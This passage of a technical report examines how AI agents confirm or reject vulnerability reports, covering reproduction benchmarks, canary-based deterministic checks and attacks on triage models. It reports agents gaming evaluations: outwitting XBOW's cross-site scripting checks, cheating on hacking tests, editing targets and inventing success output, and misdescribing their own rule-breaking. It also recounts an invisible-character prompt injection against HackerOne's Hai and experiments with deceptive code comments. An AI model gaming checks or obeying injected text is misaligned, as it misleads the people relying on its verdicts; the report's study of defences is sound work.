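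The researchers also tried AXE on rougher hints. They ran Semgrep, a scanner that matches patterns in code, on a vulnerable version of the AI-agent platform Letta, and gave AXE nine of the scanner's findings. Four led to working exploits. Manual inspection found no way for an attacker to reach the other five.

Only one of the four findings that led to successful attacks pointed directly at the code that the exploit used. Two others pointed elsewhere, but AXE used them to reach the same known flaw. The fourth was harmless as reported, because a fixed list limited what the code could load, but AXE found a different vulnerability nearby. All four results are useful to a developer. A bounty programme, however, needs to know whether the report itself is right, and an attack can succeed even when the report is wrong. The record should show which code the attack used, so that someone can compare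 it with the code in the report.

It should also keep the full log of the attack. In 11 of the 12 CVE-Bench successes, the researchers could repeat the attack from AXE's written instructions. In the twelfth, the log contained the correct steps, but the instructions also included steps that did not work.

On Letta, AXE used an average of 1.38 million input tokens (the units of text a model reads) per finding and 723,000 per success. This implies about 1.9 million per failure, more than two and a half times as many as per success. When many reports are false, the agent uses most of its tokens on attacks that never work, so the operator's spending limit partly determines which real vulnerabilities it confirms.

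### Getting the software to run

CVE-Bench supplies working copies of its targets, so AXE did not have to build them. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also had agents build the targets. They tested three agents, each with three models, on 80 web vulnerabilities. Given only the source code, the agents produced a working environment in 20% to 39% of cases.

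Attacks were also difficult when the researchers supplied the environment and the exact location of the flaw. With the agent OpenHands and the model Claude Sonnet 4, 70% of the 80 attack programs ran without errors, but only 21% triggered the vulnerability. About 39 programs ran cleanly but did not trigger it, so a clean exit does not confirm a vulnerability.

Success depended heavily on how much software had to be running. In the full task, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 63% of one type of flaw found in JavaScript libraries, which need little more than installation. It reproduced none of the SQL injections, in which an attacker's input changes a database query, because the affected applications also needed a working database. Logging in was another obstacle, and the researchers made it harder by banning browsers.

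The models date from 2025, so the rates are probably too low for today's models, but logging in is still a practical problem. PentesterLab (2026) describes a bug-hunting bot that at one point used 80% of its tokens trying to log in. Its builders then set aside a physical computer to stay logged in and pass fresh sessions to the agents. A vendor testing its own product can avoid much of this problem by preparing environments and test accounts in advance.

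### What "validated" means in a scanner

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer scanners that validate findings before showing them to a customer, but the two companies use "validate" for different kinds of work.

OpenAI's hosted scanner, Codex Security, tries to reproduce likely vulnerabilities in a clean container. According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, the scanner marks a finding as validated if the reproduction succeeds. Otherwise the finding stays unvalidated, and the logs show what the scanner tried so that an engineer can try again. Customers can also configure an environment for their project. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* explains that the scanner can then test a finding in the running system, which gives stronger evidence.

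OpenAI's *Codex Security plugin*, which developers run in their own sessions, has a looser standard. Its validation stage "tests or otherwise verifies" plausible findings. According to Tessl's *Security Validation*, a registry copy of OpenAI's instructions for this stage, the agent should use the strongest realistic method, such as causing a crash, following the program in a debugger, running a focused test or attacking through an interface that users can reach. If none of these is practical, it may trace the attack by reading the code.

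A finding can therefore pass the plugin's validation without anyone having run the attack, so the instructions require the agent to record its method and any gap in the proof. They also tell it to base its confidence on the evidence rather than on how dangerous that type of flaw sounds.

Anthropic's scanner, Claude Security, has the model review its own findings. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* describes a multi-stage verification in which Claude challenges its results, and Anthropic's *Claude Security* adds that it tries to prove or disprove each one. Every finding comes with steps to reproduce it, but the help page does not say that the scanner carries them out. Until somebody follows those steps, a customer should treat a verified finding as one that Claude still considered valid on a second reading. Anthropic also warns that results vary between scans, so a finding that disappears from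 the next scan may not have been fixed.

### How a test can mislead

A working proof of concept can rule out a false report only if the test resembles the system an attacker would face. JKU's *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, a security researcher's essay on AI bug-finding, gives the usual argument for requiring one, which is that a proof of concept won't trigger if the vulnerability isn't real.

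**Old versions.** When a reproduction fails at Elastic, it is often because the researcher tested an old, unpatched version. An agent that installs the same old version will confirm a flaw that no longer exists in the current product. AXE's extra discovery in Letta was such a flaw, since the developers had already replaced the vulnerable code in the latest release.

Documentation also goes out of date. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a report claiming that Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly code, broke a rule of the Rust programming language. The paper's agent compared two versions of the Rust documentation, saw that the rule had changed and correctly rejected the report.

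The record should contain the version number that the running product returned, because the installation may not have provided the version the agent requested. If the attack works on the researcher's version and fails on the newest, the vendor has probably fixed the flaw. But a later release may only have changed something the proof depends on, so somebody should find the fix before closing the report.

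**Unusual settings.** Other failed reproductions at Elastic show behaviour that is expected under the researcher's own configuration. The same problem can arise when agents search for bugs. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model testing zlib, a widely used compression library, compiled several variants of it to reach code that the default build hides. This is a sensible way to search, but a crash in one of those variants affects only people who build zlib in the same way.

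The checker can list every difference between the tested configuration and the default, and ask whether real customers use each setting or whether an attacker could switch it on. Leaving settings at their defaults can also mislead. In three of AXE's failures, the agent had ignored a setting or feature that the attack needed.

An attack can succeed on a test copy because the copy lacks a defence that the real system has. Suppose the print shop's public website passes every request through a gateway that checks who owns an invoice. An agent builds a test copy with the invoice service but no gateway, requests a stranger's invoice and receives it. The same request would fail on the real site. Someone could catch the mistake by comparing the list of components running in the copy with the route that a customer's request takes in production.

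A test copy can also lack something the attack needs. For safety, Elastic's test containers have no internet access by default, so an attack that must contact the researcher's server would fail there even if the flaw were real. *Mjolnir* (2026), a system that tests security firmware, faces a similar limit when a flaw depends on hardware its test setup cannot imitate. The agent labels this a limitation of the test and leaves the finding open as unverified.

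**Calls that no attacker could make.** A programmer can call any function directly from a test, but an attacker usually has to go through a web page, a file or a command. The print shop might have an internal function that returns any invoice by number. Calling it directly doesn't prove a vulnerability if every page that uses it first checks that the customer is allowed to see the invoice. The instructions in *PROBE* (2026), a study of bugs found by coding agents, therefore require the proof to start where a real user would. They also tell the agent to name the most likely reason that the finding is false, such as an earlier check, and to send the attack through that check.

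In the zlib test, GPT-5.5-Cyber produced a real crash that could happen only if the program using zlib had put the library in an extremely unlikely state. The model logged the crash as unreachable and moved on. According to Trail of Bits, weaker models tend to report such crashes.

A trace lists the functions that ran, in order. It shows where the attack entered and whether it reached the flaw at all. In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) had models write exploits for 20 known Java vulnerabilities. Of 338 runs, 116 passed the system's own runtime checks, but traces showed that 51 of those 116 (44%) had not reached the vulnerable code.

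**Altered targets.** An agent that can edit the software may remove the check that stops the attack, even without malicious intent. Zhao and colleagues found that agents are biased towards reporting success and sometimes invent output or produce proofs that do not work. *Antiproof* (2026), another system for proving vulnerabilities, instructs its agent not to edit the source code or guess passwords, and uses a separate script to determine whether the attack succeeded.

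Instructions alone do not stop an agent from changing the target, so the checker should compare the software before and after the agent's work. Mjolnir's reviewing agent receives the code changes, along with the last command and its output, and rejects any proof that modifies production code. An automatic check also looks for such changes, and it can lower the agent's claim but never raise it. In Rust, tests sit inside the source files, so the check has to allow additions marked as tests while rejecting changes to the program itself.

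A simpler safeguard is to build a clean copy, transfer only the proof and rerun it there. AnyPoC has an independent agent rerun each proof. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the complete system rejected 9.7 times as many false reports as general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and produced 37% more valid proofs for true ones. The rerun was one of several additions, so these gains cannot be attributed to it alone.

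### What a failed reproduction proves

All 40 vulnerabilities in CVE-Bench are real, but AXE failed to reproduce 28 of them. A programme that closed a report after each failure would have wrongly dismissed 28 reports. Sajadi and colleagues therefore say that a failed run does not disprove a report, and that the report should stay in the queue for a person to review.

How much a failure should lower confidence depends on how often the agent reproduces vulnerabilities that are real. Take 100 reports, of which half are valid, and assume that the agent never confirms an invalid one:

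| Valid reports the agent can reproduce | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Valid reports among the unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 85 | 35 (41%) |
| 80% | 40 | 60 | 10 (17%) |
| 90% | 45 | 55 | 5 (9%) |

If half of all reports are valid and an agent can reproduce 30% of real vulnerabilities, a report it fails to reproduce still has a 41% chance of being valid. Even if the agent can reproduce 90%, that chance is about one in 11. The share an agent can reproduce also varies by type of flaw. In Liu and colleagues' results, the agent reproduced none of the real SQL injection vulnerabilities, so its failure to reproduce one would not have been evidence that the report was invalid.

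What a failed attempt shows also depends on why it failed. If the software never started, the agent has learned nothing about the vulnerability. OpenAI's validation instructions say that setup errors, compilation errors and missing dependencies are not immediate evidence against a finding. If the software ran but the attack never reached the suspected code, the agent may have chosen the wrong route to it. In one AXE run, the agent sent badly formed requests, got no useful response and mistook this for a defence.

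AnyPoC's basic output is either a valid proof or an empty result, and an empty result can mean that the report is false or that the system could not build a proof. This ambiguity is reasonable when the aim is to find new bugs. Zhao and colleagues started with more than two thousand candidate reports and ended with 121 new bugs, 108 of them confirmed by developers, and a missed bug left the maintainers no worse off than before. In a bounty programme, however, a researcher is waiting for an answer, and treating empty results as rejections would dismiss valid work.

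A failed test is strong evidence against a report only when it shows what stopped the attack. For the invented Elasticsearch report, such a test would use the researcher's version and settings. The server would copy data from a permitted machine, then refuse to copy from the internal machine because it was not on the list of permitted machines.

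## Checking the proof without a model

After an attack has run, a person or a program has to decide whether it worked. At Elastic, Claude does this by interpreting the output. The alternative is deterministic validation, in which ordinary code checks the evidence and always gives the same verdict on the same evidence. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt presented this method at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. He works at XBOW, whose AI agents attack web applications to find vulnerabilities.

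In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt reported that asking a model whether a vulnerability is real produces a very high rate of false confirmations, a problem made worse by how rare real vulnerabilities are. Letting the model run commands did not fix this. In one of his examples, a quoting mistake made an agent read the password file on its own machine instead of the target's. XBOW therefore tells the agent what kind of evidence to supply and tests that evidence with code that uses no AI.

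For example, to check a suspected SQL injection, XBOW asks the agent for two requests, one that makes the database pause for one second and one that makes it pause for five. The code sends both and measures the difference in response times. The agent still does the creative work, such as working out what format the application expects, but its assessment of the result has no effect on the verdict.

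### Validators with and without the target's help

Dolan-Gavitt sorts validators by whether they need the target's cooperation and whether a person has to set them up. Many of them use canaries.

| Validator | What it needs | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Canary in a server file, a database or an internal web server | Control of the target; software plants it | Large scans of open-source software |
| Canary in another user's private data or an administrator's page | A person to choose the place and plant it | Targeted searches |
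| Browser and web-cache checks, such as cross-site scripting | Nothing from the target | Bug bounties |
| Rules of thumb for file access, SQL injection and server-side requests | Nothing from the target | Bug bounties, with somewhat more false confirmations |

The last row involves a choice between two kinds of error. If XBOW cannot plant a file, it can ask the agent for a request that returns a standard system file, but this allows more false confirmations because something else might produce similar text. It can instead require a script that returns any file the checker names. This is harder to fake, but the requirement rules out real flaws that expose only certain files.

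XBOW tried its validators on applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. It attacked each selected application 100 times for each of four groups of flaws. By the time of the talk, it had reported 174 vulnerabilities, 22 of which had CVEs, and had about 650 more issues to report. Dolan-Gavitt said that tracking down maintainers was the hardest part to automate. XBOW's tool also became the first non-human to top HackerOne's US leaderboard, with 285 reported vulnerabilities, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

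These results don't establish the "zero false positives" in the talk's title. Most of the 174 had no CVE yet, and XBOW itself promises only "near-zero" in the description of its webinar, *200 Zero-Days, Zero False Positives*. About 61% of the reported flaws were cross-site scripting or open redirects, in which a link to a trusted site forwards the visitor to another one. XBOW checks both without a canary, and Dolan-Gavitt found such checks the hardest to protect against cheating.

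XBOW has since made an exception to its rule for complex business-logic findings. Ciccone (2026) writes in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?* that most of the company's checks are deterministic, but that it judges these findings against a generated threat model, which describes who might attack the system and what they should be unable to do. On its product page, XBOW now promises deterministic confirmation for its generally available classes of vulnerability and labels the others as previews. Customers who want proof that doesn't depend on a model can check whether a class is labeled a preview.

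### One canary from start to finish

Suppose a researcher reports that the print shop's template-download page can be made to return any file on the server. The shop has a test copy of its site. A canary check could go like this:

1. A setup program generates a random identifier and writes it to a file outside the folder that the website publishes. The shop's software can read the file, since otherwise even a real flaw could not expose it, but no page should serve it to a customer.
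2. The program gives the agent the file's location. It keeps only a hash of the identifier, a fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the original.
3. Before the attack, the program confirms from the server that the file contains the canary. It also requests the site's normal pages as a customer and confirms that none of them returns it.
4. The agent attacks the download page and submits the string it obtained, along with the request that produced it.
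5. The program hashes the string and compares the result with the stored hash. If they match, it builds a fresh copy with a new canary, sends the agent's request itself and compares again.

The location and hash in step 2 follow XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens*, which also tells customers to confirm that each canary is in place before the test. The second canary in step 5 guards against an agent that found the first one elsewhere, such as in a log.

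A randomly generated identifier of the usual kind has 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so an agent that made a billion guesses would have about one chance in 5 × 10²⁷ of guessing correctly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its logs of hacking tests and found that every model had tried to guess a hidden string on at least one task, but none had succeeded.

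The program can also take the string straight from the network traffic. *Mako* (2026), a system that attacks practice websites, scans every raw tool result for the canary, so the agent's own report of success does not count as proof.

A match in both rounds proves that a request that a customer could make returned the contents of a file that customers should not be able to read. It doesn't prove that the researcher described the flaw correctly, and neither did AXE's attacks on Letta. In *Ulysses*, Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues (2026) call their check "mechanism blind" because any flaw with the same effect would pass it. When they test a particular report, they also require the successful request to use the reported page, type of attack and login level.

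### Scripts, server requests and other people's accounts

Cross-site scripting runs in the victim's browser, so a secret file on the server is no use for checking it. *Antiproof* and Ulysses both exclude this type of flaw. XBOW has the agent supply a web address, with a saved login session if the page needs one. A program opens the address in an automated browser, waits for a dialog box with the expected message and confirms that the dialog came from the target's site. If the report concerns a script stored in, for example, a product review, the browser should be logged in as a different customer from the one who wrote the review, because a script that only its author can trigger harms nobody else.

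If the server passes on what it fetched, one way to check a server-side request forgery is to put a canary on an internal web server and see whether the agent retrieves it. XBOW found a flaw in the Apache Druid database this way.

In the invented Elasticsearch report, however, the researcher got back only a short status message, so the target might never return a canary. The checker can instead give the agent a fresh random string to include in the request and run a small program on the internal machine that records what arrives. Antiproof accepts this evidence only if the string came from the target and not directly from the agent. Oke and colleagues enforce the same condition with network rules that stop the agent from reaching the recording program.

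For access between accounts, the check needs a statement of who should be denied what. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), a benchmark of business-logic flaws, builds its checks from four elements, which fit the original invoice report well:

| Element | In the print shop |
|---|---|
| The person acting | Test customer A |
| The protected object | An invoice belonging to test customer B, with a canary in it |
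| The condition | Only B and the shop's staff may see it |
| The effect | The canary appears in a response to A's session |

The checker first confirms that B can see the canary and that A cannot find it by using the site normally. Then A's session sends the reported request. The specimen invoice that fooled the checker at the beginning of this report would not pass, because it contains no canary.

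If the report claims that A can *change* B's invoice, the checker needs evidence other than a secret. It can choose a random new value, ask the agent to write it into a particular field and then read the database. Oke and colleagues check unauthorised database changes this way.

### Questions a match leaves open

Retrieving a canary proves a vulnerability only if whoever planted it was right about who is allowed to read it. Dolan-Gavitt mentions web interfaces for home storage devices, many of which deliberately let the user read any file on the device. Retrieving a canary from such a device would produce an exact match but falsely confirm a vulnerability. Before the test, the operator should therefore write down who is allowed to read the canary's location, ideally with the vendor's agreement.

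Business-logic flaws are harder to check without a model because exploiting them often doesn't expose a secret. Suppose the print shop offers one discount per customer, and a customer uses it twice by placing two orders at the same moment. Code can easily count the discounted orders, but someone must first specify that the limit is one. The checks in *Discovery or Memorization?* rely on a known flaw, a working exploit and a patched version, and a new report may have none of these. XBOW's threat model supplies a generated description of the rules. If that description leaves out the discount limit, XBOW could dismiss a valid report.

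Such flaws are also difficult for agents to find. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the Ethereum Foundation uses agents to search the blockchain's software for bugs. Baxevanis found that the agents were bad at catching bugs in which each step is valid and only the order is wrong, so he has the agents suggest sequences of steps for an ordinary test program to run.

Code can check whether a server has stopped responding, but this doesn't prove that an agent has exploited a flaw, because enough traffic can overwhelm almost any server. Antiproof accepts a denial-of-service attack if the target crashes, fails its health check or never finishes its work. In one CAISI test, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw with a specially formed request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent an endless stream of random data until the server was overwhelmed,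 and the test counted this as a success. Under Elastic's rules, the intended attack would be a valid bug, but the flood of data would probably be out of scope. A better check would limit the number and size of requests, then send the same volume of harmless traffic to a fresh copy of the server. If that copy also fails, the test has shown only that the server can't handle that much traffic.

Code can measure only part of a vulnerability's severity. The test record shows whether the attack needed a login and which account it used, so code can fill in the privileges rating. Code cannot determine what the exposed data is worth or how many customers use the vulnerable setting. Baxevanis's team separately asks whether a real attacker could reach the flaw in a normal configuration and how the cost of the attack compares with the damage to the network, and a person makes the final decision.

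### How a correct match can be wrong

**Legitimate routes to the canary.** In XBOW's Docker Hub tests, many apparent successes came from agents logging in as the administrator to applications that still had their default passwords. CAISI found that someone had accidentally left the answer to one hacking exercise in a configuration file that the agents could read. XBOW warns against putting a canary in a public field, a log, an error message or a source-code archive shared with the agents, and recommends changing canaries after every assessment. Searching these places for the canary before the test takes little work and catches most such mistakes.

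**Imitated signals.** When XBOW has no control over the target, its validator measures a signal that the target itself produces. A website can return a fake password file to anyone who asks for one, as decoy systems do to waste attackers' time. It can also be slow for reasons unrelated to any flaw. XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* describes an agent that suspected an SQL injection in Z-Push, a program for synchronising e-mail. The system compared the suspicious requests with known-safe ones and reported the flaw only after the delays proved consistent.

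That comparison rules out an overloaded server, but not one designed to deceive. A hostile server without the flaw could recognise a request for a five-second pause and wait five seconds. A canary also fails if the scanned party controls the machine that holds it, because that party can read the string and return it to everyone. Against a hostile target, the checker needs its own copy of the software on its own machine, and a log of which program opened the canary file.

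**Agents that satisfy the check without finding a flaw.** Dolan-Gavitt described three ways in which models outwitted XBOW's test for cross-site scripting:

- XBOW forgot to restrict the type of address, so an agent submitted one that contained the script itself. The script ran without any flaw in the website.
- XBOW had switched off the browser rule that keeps different websites from interfering with each other. The model realised that it could rewrite the browser's history, presumably to make the script appear to come from the target.
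- XBOW accepted a fixed message in the browser's log as evidence, a weaker sign than a dialog box, and a model exploited that too.

In each case, the code correctly ran a badly written test. A deterministic check with a gap will accept the same trick every time, while a human reviewer might become suspicious.

CAISI measured how often this happens on a private version of CVE-Bench, the benchmark from the AXE tests. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of the logs, for example by crashing the server without using the intended flaw. That is a share of all attempts, so the share of apparent successes is higher. If an agent appeared to succeed in 30% of its attempts, a 4.8% rate of cheating would account for about one success in six.

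Newer models still try to cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2026, found that every model it examined sometimes attempted to break the rules of a hacking test. The rate of attempts for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI believes that none of the attempts affected its published results. It found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried, so an operator cannot assume that the next model will try less often.

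Checks that come with a proof deserve the least trust. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, reran vulnerability reproductions from research on AI agents, mostly from one collection of 102. He took 30 cases in which the proof had signalled success and ran them on software that should have contained the fix, and 20 still signalled success. One proof crashed OpenSSL by calling a function with an empty value, which crashes the fixed version too. Another script reported success without testing anything. Chen also repeated 19 cases with harmless input, and seven still signalled success. He describes his results as exploratory, and they are weaker evidence about careful checks than about careless ones.

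Both of his controls are easy to copy. A proof should fail on harmless input and on the fixed version. A new report usually has no fix yet, so only the harmless-input control is available until the developers write one.

The result can also depend on the build, as it did for zlib. Some crashes that Baxevanis's agents found happened only in a debug build, which has extra checks for developers, and not in the version users run.

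Well-designed automatic checks can be accurate. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities that coding agents introduce, repeated the attacks by hand in 100 cases that its automatic check had marked as vulnerable, and confirmed all 100. Even with no errors in 100 cases, the true rate of false confirmations could be as high as about 3%, and the sample covered only the five most common types of flaw.

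### Could a model do the checking?

Dolan-Gavitt himself said that deterministic validation might not always be necessary. In his slides, he cited Google and OpenAI, which had recently reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that verified their own work. A later interview, XBOW's *War Stories with Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*, covers where models may eventually replace traditional validation, though XBOW still calls deterministic checks essential today in its summary. Cloudflare already relies partly on models for validation, and recommends using an entirely different model for it than for discovery.

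*Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* takes the opposite position, arguing that a smarter model would not solve the problem because even a perfect reasoner has no direct access to what happened on the target. This is a good argument against a model that only reads a report, but a weaker one against an agent with tools, which can measure a delay or read a server log just as XBOW's code does. The remaining risk is that the agent misreads or misreports the result. The comparison with mathematics may also be too favourable, since everything needed to check a written proof is on the page, while an exploit depends on the state of a running machine.

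Recent evidence favours checking with code, though by less than the headline figures imply. Oke and colleagues had agents judge their own exploits on artificial test cases, using three models including Claude Sonnet 5. Only 42% of the exploits that the agents declared successful were valid, and the figure for a simpler agent with the same tools was 19%. The figure for the code-based check was 100%, but "by construction", so it is not a measured result. The code could also observe the effects on the server, which the agents could not. A fairer trial would give a model the server's logs and ask it to judge somebody else's exploit.

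A skilled agent may still be dishonest about what it did. When AISI asked models about their own rule-breaking, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. A validating model should therefore read the raw record of the attack instead of the agent's account.

Models can also help write the checks. In *SmartPoC* (2025), a system for testing reported bugs in blockchain programs, a model adds code that records values as the program runs, and those values determine the verdict. Experts agreed with about 98% of the confirmations. The remaining danger is that a proof changes the program's behaviour in a way the safeguards miss.

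Antiproof is more careful at this step and has both models and people review each check before use. This is practical because one check for unauthorised file reading can serve every report of that kind. People still have to review each new test environment, because even a sound check gives wrong results if the canary is exposed there.

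## Text written to change the verdict

Most of the misleading reports described so far came from people who had misunderstood a product or exaggerated a score. Other people write text to get a particular verdict from the model. Elastic's threat model lists the report as the most likely route for such an attack, because submitting one requires no special access. But a confirming agent reads much more than the report, and different people control different parts of that material.

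### Who controls what the model reads

| Text | Who controls it | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Report body and later comments | The reporter | Anyone can become a reporter |
| Attachments, such as logs, screenshots and proof-of-concept code | The reporter | A log in a report is a claim until somebody repeats the attack |
| Code comments and function names | Whoever wrote the code | This includes outside contributors and the authors of bundled libraries |
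| Documentation | The vendor or the package author | It may describe another version |
| Package metadata, such as the description and list of dependencies | The package author | The author may be the attacker |
| Web responses | The site's owner | The page may display text from other users |
| Error messages | The software's developers | Many errors repeat part of the request |
| Test output | The software under test and the proof of concept | Either can print any text it likes |
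| Notes from other tools | The operator | The tools worked from the texts above |

A website can contain text that its owner did not write. The print shop's product pages show customer reviews, so an agent that loads a page also reads whatever customers wrote there. Pages can also contain text that visitors never notice, and Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* describes hidden instructions that reached AI agents this way. If the shop's server repeats part of a bad request in its error message, the sender has written part of that message too.

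Package authors have the most control. Splunk uses skills, which are sets of instructions, for triage. Skills can also contain scripts and reference files, and people share them through public catalogues. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker may control every part of a skill, including its metadata, dependencies and links to outside resources. The links are a problem even if nobody deceives the paper's scanner, because it examines a fixed copy of the package and whoever runs a linked page can change that page later.

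### What each author wants

A reporter who hopes for a reward wants a false confirmation, or a higher severity for a real flaw, while someone who writes a malicious package wants a false dismissal.

A vendor usually wants an accurate answer about its own code, but someone with access to that code may not. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) considers a disgruntled developer who adds deceptive comments and a compromised library that contains them. In both cases the comments become part of the vendor's code, although the vendor has no stake in what they claim.

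A third party planning an attack benefits if invented reports keep the triage team busy, and a competitor benefits if a scanner flags a harmless package. Elastic also lists reports meant to shift its system's judgement over time. The system does not yet learn from outcomes automatically, but its instructions include past acceptance rates. If Elastic had accepted 30 of 100 reports of some type and then rejected 200 invented ones, recalculating the rate would lower it from 30% to 10%, and the next valid report of that type would need stronger evidence.

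An operator can note which verdict each author in the table would prefer. A package comment admitting that some input is unchecked deserves more trust than one claiming that the input is safe, because a malicious author has no reason to write such an admission.

### Instructions and false claims

Text can change a verdict if the model obeys an instruction in it, which is called prompt injection, or if the model accepts a false claim about the software as evidence.

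Suppose the print shop does let any customer read any invoice, but the code contains a false comment that the gateway has already checked who owns the invoice. A model that relies on the comment will dismiss a real finding, even though it followed its operator's instruction to look for a check.

A filter for instructions would let this comment through, because the comment has none of the usual signs, such as text addressed to an AI system or a demand for a particular verdict. The same comment would be true and useful in another shop where the gateway does check ownership, so someone has to look at the gateway to tell the two cases apart.

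The operator could remove all comments before the model reads the code. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) recommends this and suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones. But when Thornton tested comment removal, weaker models detected fewer vulnerabilities because they also lost helpful context. Removing claims from a bounty report is impractical because the report consists almost entirely of claims, and filtering instructions out of skills is just as impractical because honest skills are made of instructions too.

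A more useful approach is to make the model find what the text describes. Capital One's VulnHunter does something similar by requiring a file and line number for every dismissal. This rule works against a false comment only if the cited line must be code that runs, because otherwise the model could cite the comment itself.

### Hidden text and HackerOne's assistant

The best-known attack on a triage assistant dates from February 2024. Two security researchers, Hazem Elsayad and Joseph Thacker, filed report 2372363 with HackerOne about its AI assistant, Hai, then in beta. They had written a mock report of a cross-site scripting flaw and added an instruction in characters invisible to a human reader.

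When the researchers asked Hai to suggest a severity for the flaw, it rated it critical. Matthews (2024) writes in *Discovering an Invisible Prompt Injection in HackerOne’s GenAI* that such a flaw would typically rate as medium. Hai also defended the reporter and argued for a large reward. Matthews works for the company that employed Elsayad.

Croft writes in *Silent Characters, Loud Breaks* that HackerOne began filtering out the characters before text reached Hai and added a warning to Hai's instructions. A retest confirmed the fix, and the researchers shared $2,500.

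The finding shows the attack was possible, but neither account gives its success rate. The finding is also old, and Hai only suggested the severity. HackerOne now says in its documentation that a user must approve any severity change Hai suggests. Approval is a weak safeguard if the user can't see what influenced the suggestion, as was the case in 2024. Showing the user the exact text the model received would help.

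Other products later had the same weakness. In 2025 Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* reported that the latest Gemini models still followed invisible instructions "quite reliably", more than a year after Google first heard of the problem. Google had not fixed it in the models or the API, so each application had to filter out the invisible characters itself.

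Ordinary code can detect invisible characters, so they are much easier to deal with than false claims. But filtering them only stops an attacker from hiding text from people, and the same instruction in visible letters would still reach the model.

### Experiments with misleading comments and notes

Thornton tested whether false comments could make models miss vulnerabilities, and found no significant effect. He wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability, and prepared versions of each that differed only in their comments. Some had no comments, some had honest ones, and others had false ones saying that a security team had approved the code or that another system checked the input. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, produced 9,366 reviews.

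Without comments, the five commercial models detected 89% to 96% of the vulnerabilities, and the three open-source models detected 53% to 72%. Misleading comments changed these rates by −5 to +4 percentage points. Elaborate deceptions, such as invented review records with named reviewers, were no more effective than simple ones. The models had more trouble with some types of flaw, including race conditions and complicated authorisation logic, whatever the comments said.

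This is evidence against the idea that any reassuring comment will fool a reviewer, but it does not rule out a small effect. Thornton's statistical test counts only the programs on which a model's answer changed. If false comments had made a model miss five vulnerabilities it otherwise caught, and catch none it otherwise missed, the result would still not have been statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about one time in 16. Thornton tried the elaborate deceptions on only 30 programs, which were easier than average. The programs were also short and written for the experiment, so a model could often find the flaw from the code itself.

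Liu and Gao reached a different result in *Trusting the Tool*, which summarises Shahriar and colleagues' work on outside cues and reports a new experiment. They took pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one fixed, and asked models to judge each function with notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes were true, while others falsely described a missing check as present or an existing check as missing. Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes about the same operations, so the difference in the models' judgements reflects whether the notes were true, not just whether the models had notes.

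For the model they call deepseek-chat, the results were:

| Functions | Correct with true notes | Correct with false notes |
|---|---|---|
| 83 vulnerable functions, with false assurances | 75% | 64% |
| 67 fixed functions, with false alarms | 67% | 79% |

The false assurances led the model to clear ten vulnerable functions that it had caught with true notes, while it caught only one that it had missed with true notes. The false alarms made it more accurate, apparently because it looked for the check reported missing and found it.

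Four of the seven models that Liu and Gao added later lost 13 to 19 points on vulnerable functions, while two of the models they had tested earlier were hardly affected, partly because they called almost everything vulnerable. To allow for this, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards what it claimed. Across the seven added models, false assurances moved verdicts 16 percentage points further than false alarms did (95% confidence interval 10 to 24).

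This asymmetry helps anyone who wants a real vulnerability dismissed. A false report that a check is missing is the kind of claim these models examined most closely. A reporter may find it easier to exaggerate a real flaw, because models tend to overrate severity.

Presenting the assurances to the model as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the original functions, but the gain did not reappear on new ones. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step and then show it which notes had failed. On unseen functions, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

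Thornton's results also support using notes from other tools. His most effective defence was to give the model a conventional code scanner's warnings and ask it to verify them. Detection rose to 96.9%, and the models found 47% of the vulnerabilities they had missed before. But Thornton had already confirmed that such scanners could detect every vulnerability in his test, so the warnings were better than a real project could expect. Liu and Gao's results suggest passing on a scanner's warnings, which models tend to check, but verifying any finding that code is safe before the model sees it.

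The reason the two studies disagree is unclear. Both tested DeepSeek Chat, though perhaps in different versions. Liu and Gao's false claims came from an analysis tool, and a model may give those more weight than a comment. Their functions came from real projects and were probably harder to judge. However, a model could disprove every false note by reading the function it was given. The comment about the print shop's gateway concerns code somewhere else, so a model that sees only the invoice function cannot disprove it. Real deceptions could therefore work better than these false notes.

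### Attackers who can try again

Thornton wrote his comments in advance and did not revise them when they failed, but a real attacker could. *Trusting the Tool* summarises work by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who targeted the descriptions that accompany proposed code changes. They revised the descriptions repeatedly and got 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities past review systems used in production. Crude versions sometimes backfired because the reviewer treated them as suspicious.

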